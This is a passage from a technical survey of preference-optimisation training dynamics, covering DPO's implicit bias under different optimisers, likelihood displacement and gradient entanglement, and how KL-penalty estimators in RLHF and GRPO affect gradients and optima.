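Fan and Szepesvári derive such timescales for learning rates that decrease during training. If the rate falls like 1/√t, the updates become gradient-like after a number of steps proportional to log²(1/ε). Lowering ε from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ roughly quadruples this number. The number of steps needed to reach a given Euclidean margin grows as a power of 1/ε, so the same change roughly squares it. In tests on eight synthetic datasets with ε = 10⁻¹¹, about 83% of the gap between the two solutions' Euclidean margins remained after the updates had become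 strongly gradient-like. Fan and Szepesvári add that the late change in direction can improve or worsen predictions on new data, depending on the data.

The result without epsilon is more relevant to ordinary DPO runs, because typical gradients in Kruzhilov's AdamW runs were far larger than the default epsilon. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that Adam with ε = 10⁻⁸ behaved like Adam without epsilon over a million steps. They used a linear model and 50 random points, and chose from ten random datasets the one on which the two solutions differed most, so their test shows the direction of the effect but not its usual size.

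All these proofs assume that every step uses the full dataset. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that when Adam instead processes one example per step, the direction it converges to depends on the data, and on some constructed datasets it is the Euclidean maximum-margin direction.

In the nine-pair example, the direction in which Adam moves the weights depends on the batch size. With all nine pairs in each batch, Adam moves along (1, 1) from the first step because it rescales each weight's gradient separately. With one pair per step, the first weight has a non-zero gradient in eight steps out of nine, and the second in one out of nine. While the non-zero gradients are still similar in size, the ratio between the two weights' average gradients is 8 to 1, and the ratio between their root-mean-square gradients is √8 to 1. If Adam's average of squared gradients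 covers many passes through the data, the weights therefore move along (√8, 1), or about (2.8, 1). The held-out pair then has a negative margin, whereas full-batch Adam gives it a positive one.

### DPO as a linear classifier

A language model isn't linear in its weights, but for small changes it is approximately so. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, use this to apply Soudry and colleagues' theorem to DPO. They replace the scaled margin of pair i with its linear approximation at the start of training:

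βΔᵢ ≈ Φᵢ · w, where Φᵢ = β[∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x)]

The features Φᵢ stay fixed. This is the neural tangent kernel approximation, a standard tool for analysing networks whose weights change little. Sasaki and Sato also assume that the pairs are separable and that gradient descent takes infinitesimally small steps. The total change in the weights is then a weighted sum of the features,

w = Σᵢ AᵢΦᵢ

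where Aᵢ adds up σ(−βΔᵢ), the weight that DPO gives pair i, over the whole run. The direction tends to the Euclidean maximum-margin direction, and a few support pairs account for a growing share of the sum. On 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, they calculate that the linear model has at most 14 support pairs for GPT-2 Small and at most 11 for GPT-2 Medium.

The test of the prediction measured the share of the total weight held by the top 10% of 1,000 pairs. An even spread would give 10%.

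| Model | After epoch 1 | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 10.9% | 39.6% after epoch 1,000 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 11.0% | 43.7% after epoch 1,000 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 11.8% | 52.5% after epoch 3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 11.2% | 43.8% after epoch 3 |

The weight does become concentrated, but this is weak evidence for a maximum-margin limit. DPO reduces a pair's weight as its margin grows, so pairs the model learns slowly accumulate more weight whether or not the update's direction is converging. A direct test would compare the direction of the trained update with the maximum-margin direction. Sasaki and Sato also don't state which optimiser they used, and if it was Adam, the update may not converge to the Euclidean maximum-margin direction.

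The figures for the two large models are also puzzling. Llama's share had already reached 41.8% after the second epoch. Each step adds between 0 and 1 to a pair's total, so a jump that large requires the first epoch's additions to average no more than about 0.2. But every pair starts at 0.5, and the first epoch's weights were spread almost evenly. The measure may therefore not be a plain running total.

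Sasaki and Sato also claim that most entries of each Φᵢ are close to zero, because the gradients from tokens shared by the two responses cancel. In five models with between 124 million and 9 billion parameters, more than 90% of the entries in a representative DPO feature vector were near zero, against 4% to 20% for supervised fine-tuning. They conclude that models trained with DPO on different tasks should interfere less when merged. Their measure of interference was 11 to 35 times smaller for DPO.

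Part of that difference may come from the factor of β in the DPO features, which the fine-tuning features do not have. At β = 0.1, this factor alone would make the DPO figure ten times smaller and push more entries below any fixed threshold for "near zero". Two other comparisons that don't depend on this factor still favour DPO. The overlap between the most strongly affected parameters was 11% to 25% for DPO and 49% to 68% for fine-tuning. When the researchers merged GPT-2 Medium models trained for helpfulness and harmlessness, performance on each task fell by about 0.03 with DPO and by 0.10 to 0.11 with fine-tuning.

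### Stopping before the limit

A run that stops early can rank responses differently from the limit of the same run. On the nine pairs above, gradient descent on the DPO loss with β = 0.1 proceeds as follows, with training time in multiples of the first row:

| Training time | Mean loss | Δ, eight polite pairs | Δ, accurate pair | Δ, held-out pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 3.6 | 0.5 | −2.9 |
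| 10 | 0.17 | 19.5 | 4.4 | −12.9 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 43.4 | 21.8 | −10.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 89.9 | 69.0 | +13.7 |

The first update is in the direction (8, 1), because every pair starts with the same weight and eight of them favour politeness. The held-out margin becomes positive only when the mean loss has fallen to about 0.003, at a training time of roughly 720. Full-batch Adam has the same limiting direction, (1, 1), but follows it from the start, and at a mean loss of 0.54 it gives the held-out pair a Δ of +1.6. Two optimisers with the same limiting direction can therefore give different results in every run of realistic length.

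Early stopping also has statistical benefits when labels are noisy. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) analyses linear models with more parameters than training examples. Labels are drawn at random with probabilities given by a logistic model, so no classifier can predict every new label. The training set is still separable because the model has enough parameters to fit the noise.

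Under these assumptions, a model trained by gradient descent is calibrated if training stops at the right time, meaning that its predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the dataset grows. If training continues indefinitely, the model becomes ever more confident and is not calibrated, and its expected loss on new data grows without bound. For a broad class of such problems, training this way also needs exponentially many examples to get close to the best possible error rate, while early stopping needs only polynomially many.

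Wu, Bartlett and colleagues compare stopping early with adding an explicit penalty on the Euclidean length of the weights. When they match each stopping time to a penalty strength, the ratio of the two solutions' lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415, and their directions differ by at most 45 degrees. This supports the common description of early stopping as a form of regularisation, but it doesn't make the two methods interchangeable. In the one-pair example, the directions (2, 1) and (1, 1) are only 18 degrees apart but rank the held-out pair in opposite ways.

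The theorems give no practical rule for when to stop, because their stopping time depends on the true parameters, which nobody knows. A single stopping time also can't suit every pair. If 73% of annotators would prefer the chosen response in each of the nine pairs, the calibrated Δ is 10 for all of them. In the table, the ninth pair is still below 4.4 when the eight polite pairs pass 10.

### How much carries over to fine-tuning

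DPO runs normally end far from the limit. In Kruzhilov's runs on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, the losses were still above 0.5 after six epochs. In the nine-pair example, losses this high occur around the first row of the table or earlier, when the majority of pairs still determines the direction. Learning-rate schedules that fall to zero by the end of a run also cap how far the weights can move. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a fine-tuned model is near any maximum-margin solution.

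Contradictory labels change the limit itself. Ji and colleagues extend their theorem to data that are only partly separable. In directions where labels conflict, the weights converge to a finite value, and in the remaining directions they grow without limit. If the accurate pair in the example receives two more votes, one for each response, the tally becomes two to one. Its Δ then converges to (ln 2)/β, or 6.9 at β = 0.1, while the margin of the polite pairs keeps growing. The direction tends to (1, 0) instead of (1, 1), and the model prefers the rejected held-out response at every stage of training, whereas without the two extra votes it would prefer the chosen response in the limit.

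The assumption that the model is linear is also doubtful. Soudry and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for deep networks, but only if a single layer is trained and the network's on-off units eventually stop switching. Sasaki and Sato acknowledge that their approximation may not hold throughout the training of a large model. Kruzhilov found that the gradient of Δ with respect to the weights grew during training, whereas in a linear model it would stay constant.

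Only the conclusions that don't depend on a limit still hold. Adam's first step, with a negligible epsilon, moves every weight with a non-zero gradient by the same amount, whether or not the model is linear or the pairs are separable. SGD's first step is proportional to the gradient, so the two optimisers start in different directions on the same loss. The link function also affects the balance between pairs at any finite margin. These differences can change which responses a model prefers after a few hundred steps, but the maximum-margin theorems cannot predict which ones.

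## Equal margins with different response probabilities

Two runs can reach the same margin on every training pair but end with different probabilities for the responses, because DPO, IPO and every other loss that depends only on Δ constrain only the difference between the two log-probabilities.

Suppose the reference gives the chosen and rejected responses a probability of 0.05 each, and all other responses together 0.90. Each of the policies below makes the chosen response nine times as probable as the rejected one. They therefore share a Δ of ln 9, about 2.2, and at β = 0.1 a DPO loss of 0.589:

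| Policy | Chosen | Rejected | All other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Both rise | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Both fall | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.99 |

A user who samples from these models would see the chosen response 9%, 72% or 0.9% of the time. The loss is the same for all three, so the outcome depends on how training changes the weights. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses.

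### A policy that favours a response outside the pair

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give an extreme example. It has three possible responses and one comparison, in which y₁ beats y₂:

| Policy | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One minimiser of the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| RLHF with PPO | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the policy gives the preferred response y₁ probability a and the rejected response y₂ probability b, and the reference model gives both the same probability. Then Δ = log(a/b), and the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), which is zero whenever b = 0 and a > 0. A policy with a = 0.1 and b = 0 that puts the other 0.9 on a response that was never compared therefore has the same loss as a policy that always gives y₁.

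The probability of y₂ has to be almost exactly zero for the loss to be small. With a = 0.1, b = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the loss is still 0.49. Keeping a and β fixed, reducing the loss to 0.0067 requires b to be about 2 × 10⁻²³.

The reference's zero for y₃ matters more. A response with zero probability under the reference also has zero probability at the RLHF optimum, but Rafailov and colleagues' equivalence result excludes such references. Suppose instead that the reference gives y₃ a probability of 0.01 and the other two 0.495 each. At β = 0.1, RLHF would then also make y₃ nine times as probable as y₁ if the reward model scored y₃ 0.61 higher than y₁. A reward model fitted only to the comparison of y₁ and y₂ could score y₃ that high, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that reward models can overrate unfamiliar responses. The example therefore proves that the DPO loss permits the bad policy,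 but not that RLHF always avoids it.

It also doesn't show that training would reach this policy. Imagine a model with a separate adjustable score for each response, which it converts into probabilities with the usual softmax function. A small DPO step raises the chosen response's score by some amount δ and lowers the rejected one's by δ. The chosen response's log-probability then changes by about

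δ(1 − π_w + π_l)

where π_w and π_l are the two responses' probabilities. This is always positive, so in such a model the chosen response can only gain.

In a neural network, the same weights affect many responses, so the responses don't have separate scores. Xu and colleagues trained a small network on a problem with eight prompts and eight responses, using preference data that covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23.

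### How lowering one response drags down another

A language model computes a score for each possible next token from a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. The score is the inner product of the hidden state with a vector belonging to the token. Suppose that these vectors have only two entries, that training changes only the hidden state, and that an annotator prefers "No" to "Never". The gradient of Δ is the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never", which is (1, −1) with the illustrative values below. Moving the hidden state by that amount has the following effect:

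| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (−2, 0) | −2 | 0.85 | 0.135 |
| Never (rejected) | (−3, 1) | −4 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Yes | (2, 0) | +2 | 0.10 | 0.864 |

DPO has raised the margin by 2, as it is designed to, but the model now answers "Yes". On the first entry, "Never" is further from "Yes" than "No" is, so moving away from "Never" also means moving towards "Yes". The resulting policy is close to Xu and colleagues' bad policy, but gradient descent produced this one.

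Razin and colleagues observed the same effect in real models, which they trained with DPO on one prompt at a time, with single-token responses. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and variants of "Yes" became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but tokens with the same meaning, such as a lower-case "yes", became more likely. They call the first kind of displacement catastrophic and the second benign. Researchers had earlier attributed the effect to limited model capacity, long responses or large numbers of training examples, but these experiments show that it can occur without any of them.

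Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derived a condition that applies to any differentiable model. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities with respect to the weights. One step of gradient descent on the DPO loss changes the weights by ηc(g_w − g_l), where η is the learning rate and c = βσ(−βΔ). For a small step, the log-probabilities therefore change by approximately

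chosen: ηc(‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l)

rejected: ηc(g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖²)

The chosen response loses probability when g_w · g_l is greater than ‖g_w‖². If ρ is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, this means ρ‖g_l‖ > ‖g_w‖. The rejected gradient must be longer than the chosen one and point in a similar direction. Yuan and colleagues call this dependence of each response on the other's gradient gradient entanglement. With ρ = 0.8, the changes in units of ηc are:

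| ‖g_w‖ | ‖g_l‖ | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.6 | −2.4 | +1.8 |
| 2 | 1 | +2.4 | +0.6 | +1.8 |
| 1 | 1 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.4 |

The margin grows by 1.8 in both of the first two rows, although the probabilities of both responses fall in one row and rise in the other. In general, the margin grows by ηc‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative.

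Because ηc is a positive factor, changing β, the learning rate or the link function can't change whether the chosen log-probability rises or falls on a single pair while the loss is still raising the margin. Changing the optimiser can reverse that direction. For example, suppose a model has two weights, with g_w = (1, 2) and g_l = (4, 1.5). SGD moves the weights along (−3, 0.5), which lowers the chosen log-probability. Adam's first step, with a negligible epsilon, moves them along (−1, 1), which raises it. Both steps increase the margin.

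### Which pairs cause displacement

If two responses differ in one word, the tokens before that word have identical gradients, which cancel in g_w − g_l. The tokens after it are the same in both responses but follow slightly different text, so their gradients are similar and cancel only partly. This similarity makes g_w and g_l more alike.

To test this, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small to label the sentiment of short statements. When the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities pointed in opposing directions, and the chosen log-probability rose. The chosen log-probability fell when both responses continued with "sentiment", and fell further when they shared a longer ending.

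On Reddit TL;DR, Yuan and colleagues found that the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses tended to fall under DPO, and noted that the rejected response's gradient often had the larger norm. SPPO, which gives each response its own target, raised the chosen log-probability and lowered the rejected one. CPO, DPOP, RRHF and SLiC-HF, which add a term for the chosen response alone, also raised the chosen log-probability.

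Shared wording turns out to be a poor guide in ordinary preference data, however. Razin and colleagues propose a measure based on hidden states, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

H_w and H_l are the sums of the model's hidden states over the tokens of each response. The formula has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition, with hidden states in place of gradients, but needs only one forward pass per example. Razin and colleagues sorted UltraFeedback by this score and trained separate models on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Chosen responses gained log-probability in the sets with low scores, and lost more of it as the scores rose. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict the losses.

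In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. Almost all hidden states in these models have positive inner products with one another, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to H_w · H_l.

### Separate weights for the winner and the loser

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, bring these losses into one framework. Every loss that depends on the two log-probabilities gives a gradient step of the form η(c_w g_w − c_l g_l). The model and the data determine g_w and g_l, while the loss determines the weights c_w and c_l. In the table, s is each method's own logistic factor, which depends on its margin:

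| Loss | Chosen weight c_w | Rejected weight c_l |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | βs | βs |
| IPO | 1/β − 2Δ | 1/β − 2Δ |
| CPO | βs + λ | βs |
| SimPO | βs/n_w | βs/n_l |
| DIL-BCE | σ(−d_w) | σ(d_l) |

DPO and IPO couple the two responses completely by always giving them equal weights. CPO adds a constant λ to the chosen response's weight, and SimPO divides each response's weight by its length, n_w or n_l, but in each method both weights still depend on a shared margin. DIL-BCE applies a separate logistic loss to each response, so its weights depend on d_w and d_l, the separate changes in the two log-probabilities.

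When ρ is positive, a small step keeps the chosen response from falling and the rejected one from rising only if

ρ‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖ ≤ c_w/c_l ≤ ‖g_l‖/(ρ‖g_w‖)

This range is the paper's "disentanglement band". For gradients of lengths 1 and 2 with ρ = 0.8, it runs from 1.6 to 2.5. DPO's ratio is always 1, which is below this range, so the probabilities of both responses fall. As ρ approaches 1, the band shrinks to a single point.

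Length normalisation can help or overshoot. For a 100-token chosen response and a 400-token rejected one, SimPO's ratio of chosen to rejected weight is 4. If the rejected gradient's norm is also four times the chosen gradient's, the band in which the chosen response becomes more probable and the rejected one less probable runs from 3.2 to 5 at ρ = 0.8, and SimPO falls inside it. If the rejected gradient's norm is only twice as large, SimPO's ratio is above the band and both responses become more probable.

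DIL-BCE also starts with a ratio of 1, because both of its weights are 0.5 while the policy matches the reference. Its first step therefore has the same direction as DPO's. But if the chosen log-probability then falls by 2 and the rejected one by 5, the ratio rises to about 130 and the loss acts almost entirely on the chosen response, a correction that DPO lacks. This may be why Chen, Wu and colleagues say the desired behaviour sometimes appears only after an early stage.

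Their remedy, reward calibration, rescales the two weights so that c_w/c_l equals ‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖, which is the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. For the gradients of lengths 1 and 2, the calibrated step raises the chosen log-probability by 0.28 and lowers the rejected one by 0.57, in the same units as before, so the margin grows by 0.85 instead of 1.8. The method changes only the gradients, so the computed loss for any given model stays the same.

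The measured benefit is hard to judge because one baseline looks unreliable. On Mistral-7B, calibration raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4. But the uncalibrated DPO model scored 22.7% on ARC, a mostly four-option test on which guessing gives about 25%. Its scores on ARC and two other benchmarks were also identical to those of DDRO, another uncalibrated run, which scored zero on both mathematics tests. Yet the DPO model scored a normal 37.6% on GSM8K, one of those two tests. A fault in training or evaluation seems more likely than displacement to explain these results.

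For the five Mistral methods with healthy baselines, the average changed by −0.05 to +0.39 points. On Qwen2.5-7B, the changes for all seven methods ranged from −0.05 to +1.33 points, with DPO gaining 0.48. The clearest positive result came from a smaller model, Pythia-2.8B, where calibrated DPO won 70.6% of its AlpacaEval 2 comparisons against the baseline. The log-probability plots also support the claim that calibration often stops the chosen response's log-probability from falling. However, Chen, Wu and colleagues derived their band for plain gradient descent but trained with AdamW, so a ratio inside the band doesn't guarantee the predicted directions.

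### Imbalance between probability gradients

In *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) trace DPO's weaknesses to a different imbalance. They differentiate the loss with respect to probabilities instead of log-probabilities, which gives −c/π_w for the chosen response and c/π_l for the rejected one. In an example from *AdaDPO* (Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2026), the chosen response has a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, so the rejected response's derivative is five times as large in magnitude. Both papers conclude that DPO mainly suppresses bad responses and neglects good ones.

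An optimiser changes weights, not probabilities, so a larger derivative with respect to a response's probability doesn't mean that probability will change more. In the model with a separate score for each response, a small step of size δ would raise the chosen probability in this example by 0.092δ and lower the rejected one by 0.022δ. The chosen probability changes about four times as much, despite its smaller derivative. In Ma and colleagues' own formula for the update, each response's change is also proportional to its current probability.

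They also contrast DPO with the reward-model loss used in RLHF, whose derivatives with respect to the two rewards are equal in size. But DPO's derivatives are also equal in size when taken with respect to its counterpart of each reward, which is β times a log-ratio. Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues acknowledge that DPO is balanced with respect to log-probabilities, and treat imbalance and displacement as separate problems.

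Their correction still changes training because it raises c_w/c_l. Basic AdaDPO multiplies the chosen response's coefficient by e^Δ, which is treated as a constant when computing gradients. At Δ = 10, this factor is about 22,000. The version that Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues tested therefore averages the log-ratios over tokens first and caps the factor at 2. For two 200-token responses, the factor is then 1.05 at Δ = 10 and 1.65 at Δ = 100, so this version stays close to DPO until the margins are large.

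The experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on UltraFeedback with 16 combinations of β and learning rate. AdaDPO's best length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 48.3%, against 46.4% for DPO, and it led in 13 of the 16 combinations. Without the length correction, it led in only nine. DPO did slightly better on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical questions, and the two methods nearly tied on MT-Bench. These results are modest evidence for the modified weights, but they don't establish that imbalance limited DPO's performance.

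### When displacement does harm

Lowering the probability of a long response has almost no direct effect. A response with a log-probability of −200 has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, so users will never see that exact text, before or after training. The decrease matters if the model also becomes less likely to produce other responses with the same merits.

DPO can make a model refuse unsafe requests less often even when the training data favours refusals. Razin and colleagues took prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and sampled two answers to each from the model they were about to train. They marked a refusal as better than an answer that complied, and used a reward model to choose between two answers of the same kind. For more than 70% of prompts, both answers were refusals. DPO training on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%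 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. As with "No" and "Never", lowering the probability of one refusal had also lowered the probability of others, and harmful answers became more likely.

Training only on pairs in which both answers complied also reduced refusals. Lowering the probability of two bad responses therefore may not make a good one more likely.

Adding an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response prevented the drop in refusal rate. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores also prevented the drop, and raised the refusal rate further than the added loss did. This filter mostly removed pairs with two answers of the same kind. Training on fewer pairs might by itself reduce the drop, but it would not explain why refusals became more common than before training.

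A high probability for the chosen responses is a much poorer goal in open-ended conversation. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, with six settings for each method. They used a reward model to compare the models' answers with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and other systems. Neither a higher likelihood of the chosen responses nor a larger gap between the likelihoods of chosen and rejected responses reliably improved the results. A curve fitted the relation between likelihood and win probability about 25% better than a straight line, which suggests that an intermediate likelihood was best.

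Models with higher likelihoods tended to have better factual recall, while those with slightly lower likelihoods tended to produce more varied output and better answers to new prompts. These are correlations across training settings, so likelihood may not be the cause, and the result depends on one reward model's scores. Razin and colleagues similarly infer from DPO's success in general instruction-following that displacement may often be harmless in that setting.

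Shi, Land and colleagues found two signs that a fall in likelihood had gone too far. The first was a drop in entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread, among the ten most likely next tokens. This entropy rises while the chosen tokens become less likely but stay in the top ten. When it starts to fall, probability is concentrating on other tokens. The second sign was a decline in the total probability of those ten tokens, which makes the output more random and can lead a model to switch languages in the middle of an answer.

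A fall in the chosen response's log-probability is usually acceptable when many different answers would be equally good, as in most conversation. It is more worrying when the chosen response is itself the target, such as a correct proof, working code or an answer copied from a stronger model, or when a small change of meaning turns a refusal into compliance. If both responses become more probable, the margin can still grow, which is a problem when training is meant to stop the model from producing the rejected response.

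## One KL-regularised objective trained by different routes

The losses compared so far train on a fixed set of preference pairs. RLHF's reinforcement-learning stage instead trains on responses the policy has just produced and uses them to estimate the KL penalty. Two implementations with the same objective, reward and β can still compute different gradients if they estimate the penalty differently or apply it in different places. DPO skips reinforcement learning but has the same optimum as RLHF under ideal conditions.

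### Three estimators of one divergence

KL(π ‖ π_ref) is an average over every response the policy could give. There are far too many to enumerate, so training code estimates the average from samples. For a sampled response y, write d for log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x). The three common estimators are

k1 = d

k2 = d²/2

k3 = d + e^(−d) − 1

k1 is the quantity that the definition of KL averages, so its mean is exactly the divergence. In k3, e^(−d) is the ratio π_ref(y | x)/π(y | x), which averages 1 over the policy's own samples, so k3 has the same mean as k1. k2 is an approximation that works well when the policy is close to the reference. k2 and k3 come from an informal post by the researcher John Schulman, according to Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*.

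Suppose there are only two responses, A and B. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference gives each 0.5. The true divergence is 0.368.

| Estimator | Value if the sample is A | Value if the sample is B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 |
| k3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 |

k3 is popular because it is never negative and usually varies less than k1. If the policy were at 0.6 and 0.4, k3's standard deviation would be about 36 times smaller than k1's. At 0.9 and 0.1 the advantage has gone, and k3's standard deviation is 2% larger.

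### What automatic differentiation leaves out

A common way to apply the penalty is to add β times an estimate to the loss and let the software differentiate it. Tang and Munos show that this generally gives the wrong gradient. The weights affect the mean of an estimator k in two ways: they change its value for each response, and they change how often the policy produces that response. The full gradient therefore has two terms:

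∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k · ∇log π(y | x)]

Automatic differentiation computes only the first, because sampled responses enter the code as fixed data.

To find out what the first term contains for each estimator, it helps to know that ∇log π averages zero over the policy's own samples:

E[∇log π] = Σ π · (∇π/π) = ∇Σ π = ∇1 = 0

The reference is fixed, so the gradient of k1 is ∇log π, which has mean zero. The gradient of the divergence therefore comes entirely from the second term, E[d · ∇log π], which the software omits.

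The gradient of k2 is d · ∇log π. Its mean is the omitted term, so k2 has the right gradient even though its value is wrong.

The gradient of k3 is (1 − e^(−d)) · ∇log π. The 1 contributes nothing on average, which leaves

−E[(π_ref/π) · ∇log π] = −Σ π_ref · ∇log π = ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π)

This is the gradient of the divergence with the two distributions swapped. (Tang and Munos call the swapped version the reverse KL, while most other papers on the subject use that name for KL(π ‖ π_ref).)

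In the example, let the adjustable weight be the logit, log[π(A)/π(B)]. A small increase in the logit raises log π(A) at a rate of 0.1 and lowers log π(B) at a rate of 0.9. The mean gradients are

k1: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−0.9) = 0

k2: 0.9 × 0.588 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−1.609) × (−0.9) = 0.198

k3: 0.9 × 0.444 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−4) × (−0.9) = 0.400

A positive gradient makes the optimiser lower the logit, which moves the policy back towards the reference. k2 gives the intended gradient, k3 gives one twice as large, and k1 adds noise without consistently moving the policy towards the reference.

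Tang and Munos point out that k3's mean gradient comes entirely from the term Schulman added to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by any constant λ gives another estimator, d + λ(e^(−d) − 1), whose mean is still the divergence but whose mean gradient is λ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π). Training on it therefore pulls the policy toward the reference ten times as hard as k3 does at λ = 10, and pushes the policy away from it at λ = −1.

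*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same gradients for the three estimators. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines k3's value with k2's gradient in one expression, "k3+", so developers can log an accurate KL estimate and train with the intended gradient.

A gradient estimate can be correct on average and still be noisy. With k2, a single sample in the example gives 0.059 nine times out of ten and 1.45 otherwise. Averaging over all possible next tokens, instead of using only the sampled one, removes this noise. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) derives an unbiased gradient estimator of this kind.

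### Putting the penalty in the reward

The older practice in RLHF is to subtract β times the estimate from the response's reward. Reinforcement learning treats the reward as a constant and multiplies it by ∇log π, so the penalty contributes E[k · ∇log π]. This is exactly the term that differentiating a loss leaves out. For k1 it is the complete gradient, since the other term is zero. The two-response example gives these mean gradients:

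| Estimator | As a loss | In the reward | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 0.198 | 0.198 |
| k2 | 0.198 | −0.101 | 0.097 |
| k3 | 0.400 | −0.202 | 0.198 |

k1 works in the reward and fails as a loss, while k2 does the opposite. k3 needs both placements, and in the reward alone it pushes the policy away from the reference. Its contribution there is the gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref) − KL(π_ref ‖ π). As the policy stops producing B, the first divergence approaches log 2 and the second grows without limit, so the supposed penalty favours eliminating B altogether.

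For a whole response treated as one choice, using k1 in the reward gives the same gradient on every sample as using k2 as a loss. Tang and Munos explain that the gradients differ when code applies k2 to each token separately, because an early token also affects the divergence of later ones. Suppose the policy and the reference each choose A or B as the first token with equal probability. After A, the policy gives the two possible second tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the reference gives each 0.5. After B, the two models agree.

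All the divergence then arises after A, so choosing A less often would reduce it. The gradient of the divergence with respect to the first token's logit is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.368, or 0.092. A token-by-token k2 loss gives zero, because the first token's log-ratio is zero. Putting k1 in the reward gives 0.092 if the code credits each token with the log-ratios of later tokens.

### How far the optimum moves

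GRPO popularised k3 as a loss. Combined with a reward, this penalty leads to a different policy from the intended one. The intended optimum is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). With the swapped divergence, Tang and Munos give the optimum as

π(y | x) = β · π_ref(y | x) / (λ − r(x, y))

where λ is now a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Both formulas raise a response's probability relative to the reference by more when its reward is higher, so the two objectives are order-equivalent. If A has a reward of 1, B has a reward of 0 and the reference gives each 0.5, the optimal probability of B is:

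| β | Intended penalty | k3 as a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 29.3% |
| 0.3 | 3.4% | 12.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 4.8% |

The difference hardly matters when the penalty is strong, but at β = 0.1 the k3 policy produces the worse response about a thousand times as often. With k1 as a loss, the optimal policy produces only A at every β, as if there were no penalty.

Tang and Munos confirmed the shift in simulations with 100 possible responses and an exactly known optimum. With k3 as a loss, the policy converged to the optimum for the swapped divergence instead of the intended one. When they removed the reward and trained only to reduce the divergence, using k1 as a loss made the divergence grow, probably because k1's zero-mean noise moved the weights at random.

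They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 7,500 mathematics problems, with a reward for correct answers, and plotted reward against distance from the reference. Using k1 as a loss led to the largest KL divergence for a given reward, whatever the value of β. Using k3 as a loss gave a similar curve to using the correct gradient. Tang and Munos suggest that this is because the policy stayed so close to the reference that the two divergences were nearly equal. The example supports this, since at probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 the intended gradient is 0.0497 and k3's is 0.0500.

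In their last experiment, the policy started far from the reference. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the divergence on the small model's own responses. With token-level losses, the correct gradient reduced the divergence, while k3 made little progress. A gradient that also accounted for later tokens reduced the divergence faster.

### Larger tests of placement

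In the most extensive comparison, *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. They used the k1 or k3 estimator, either in the reward or as a loss, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. They kept everything else the same, including the learning rate and the five samples per prompt.

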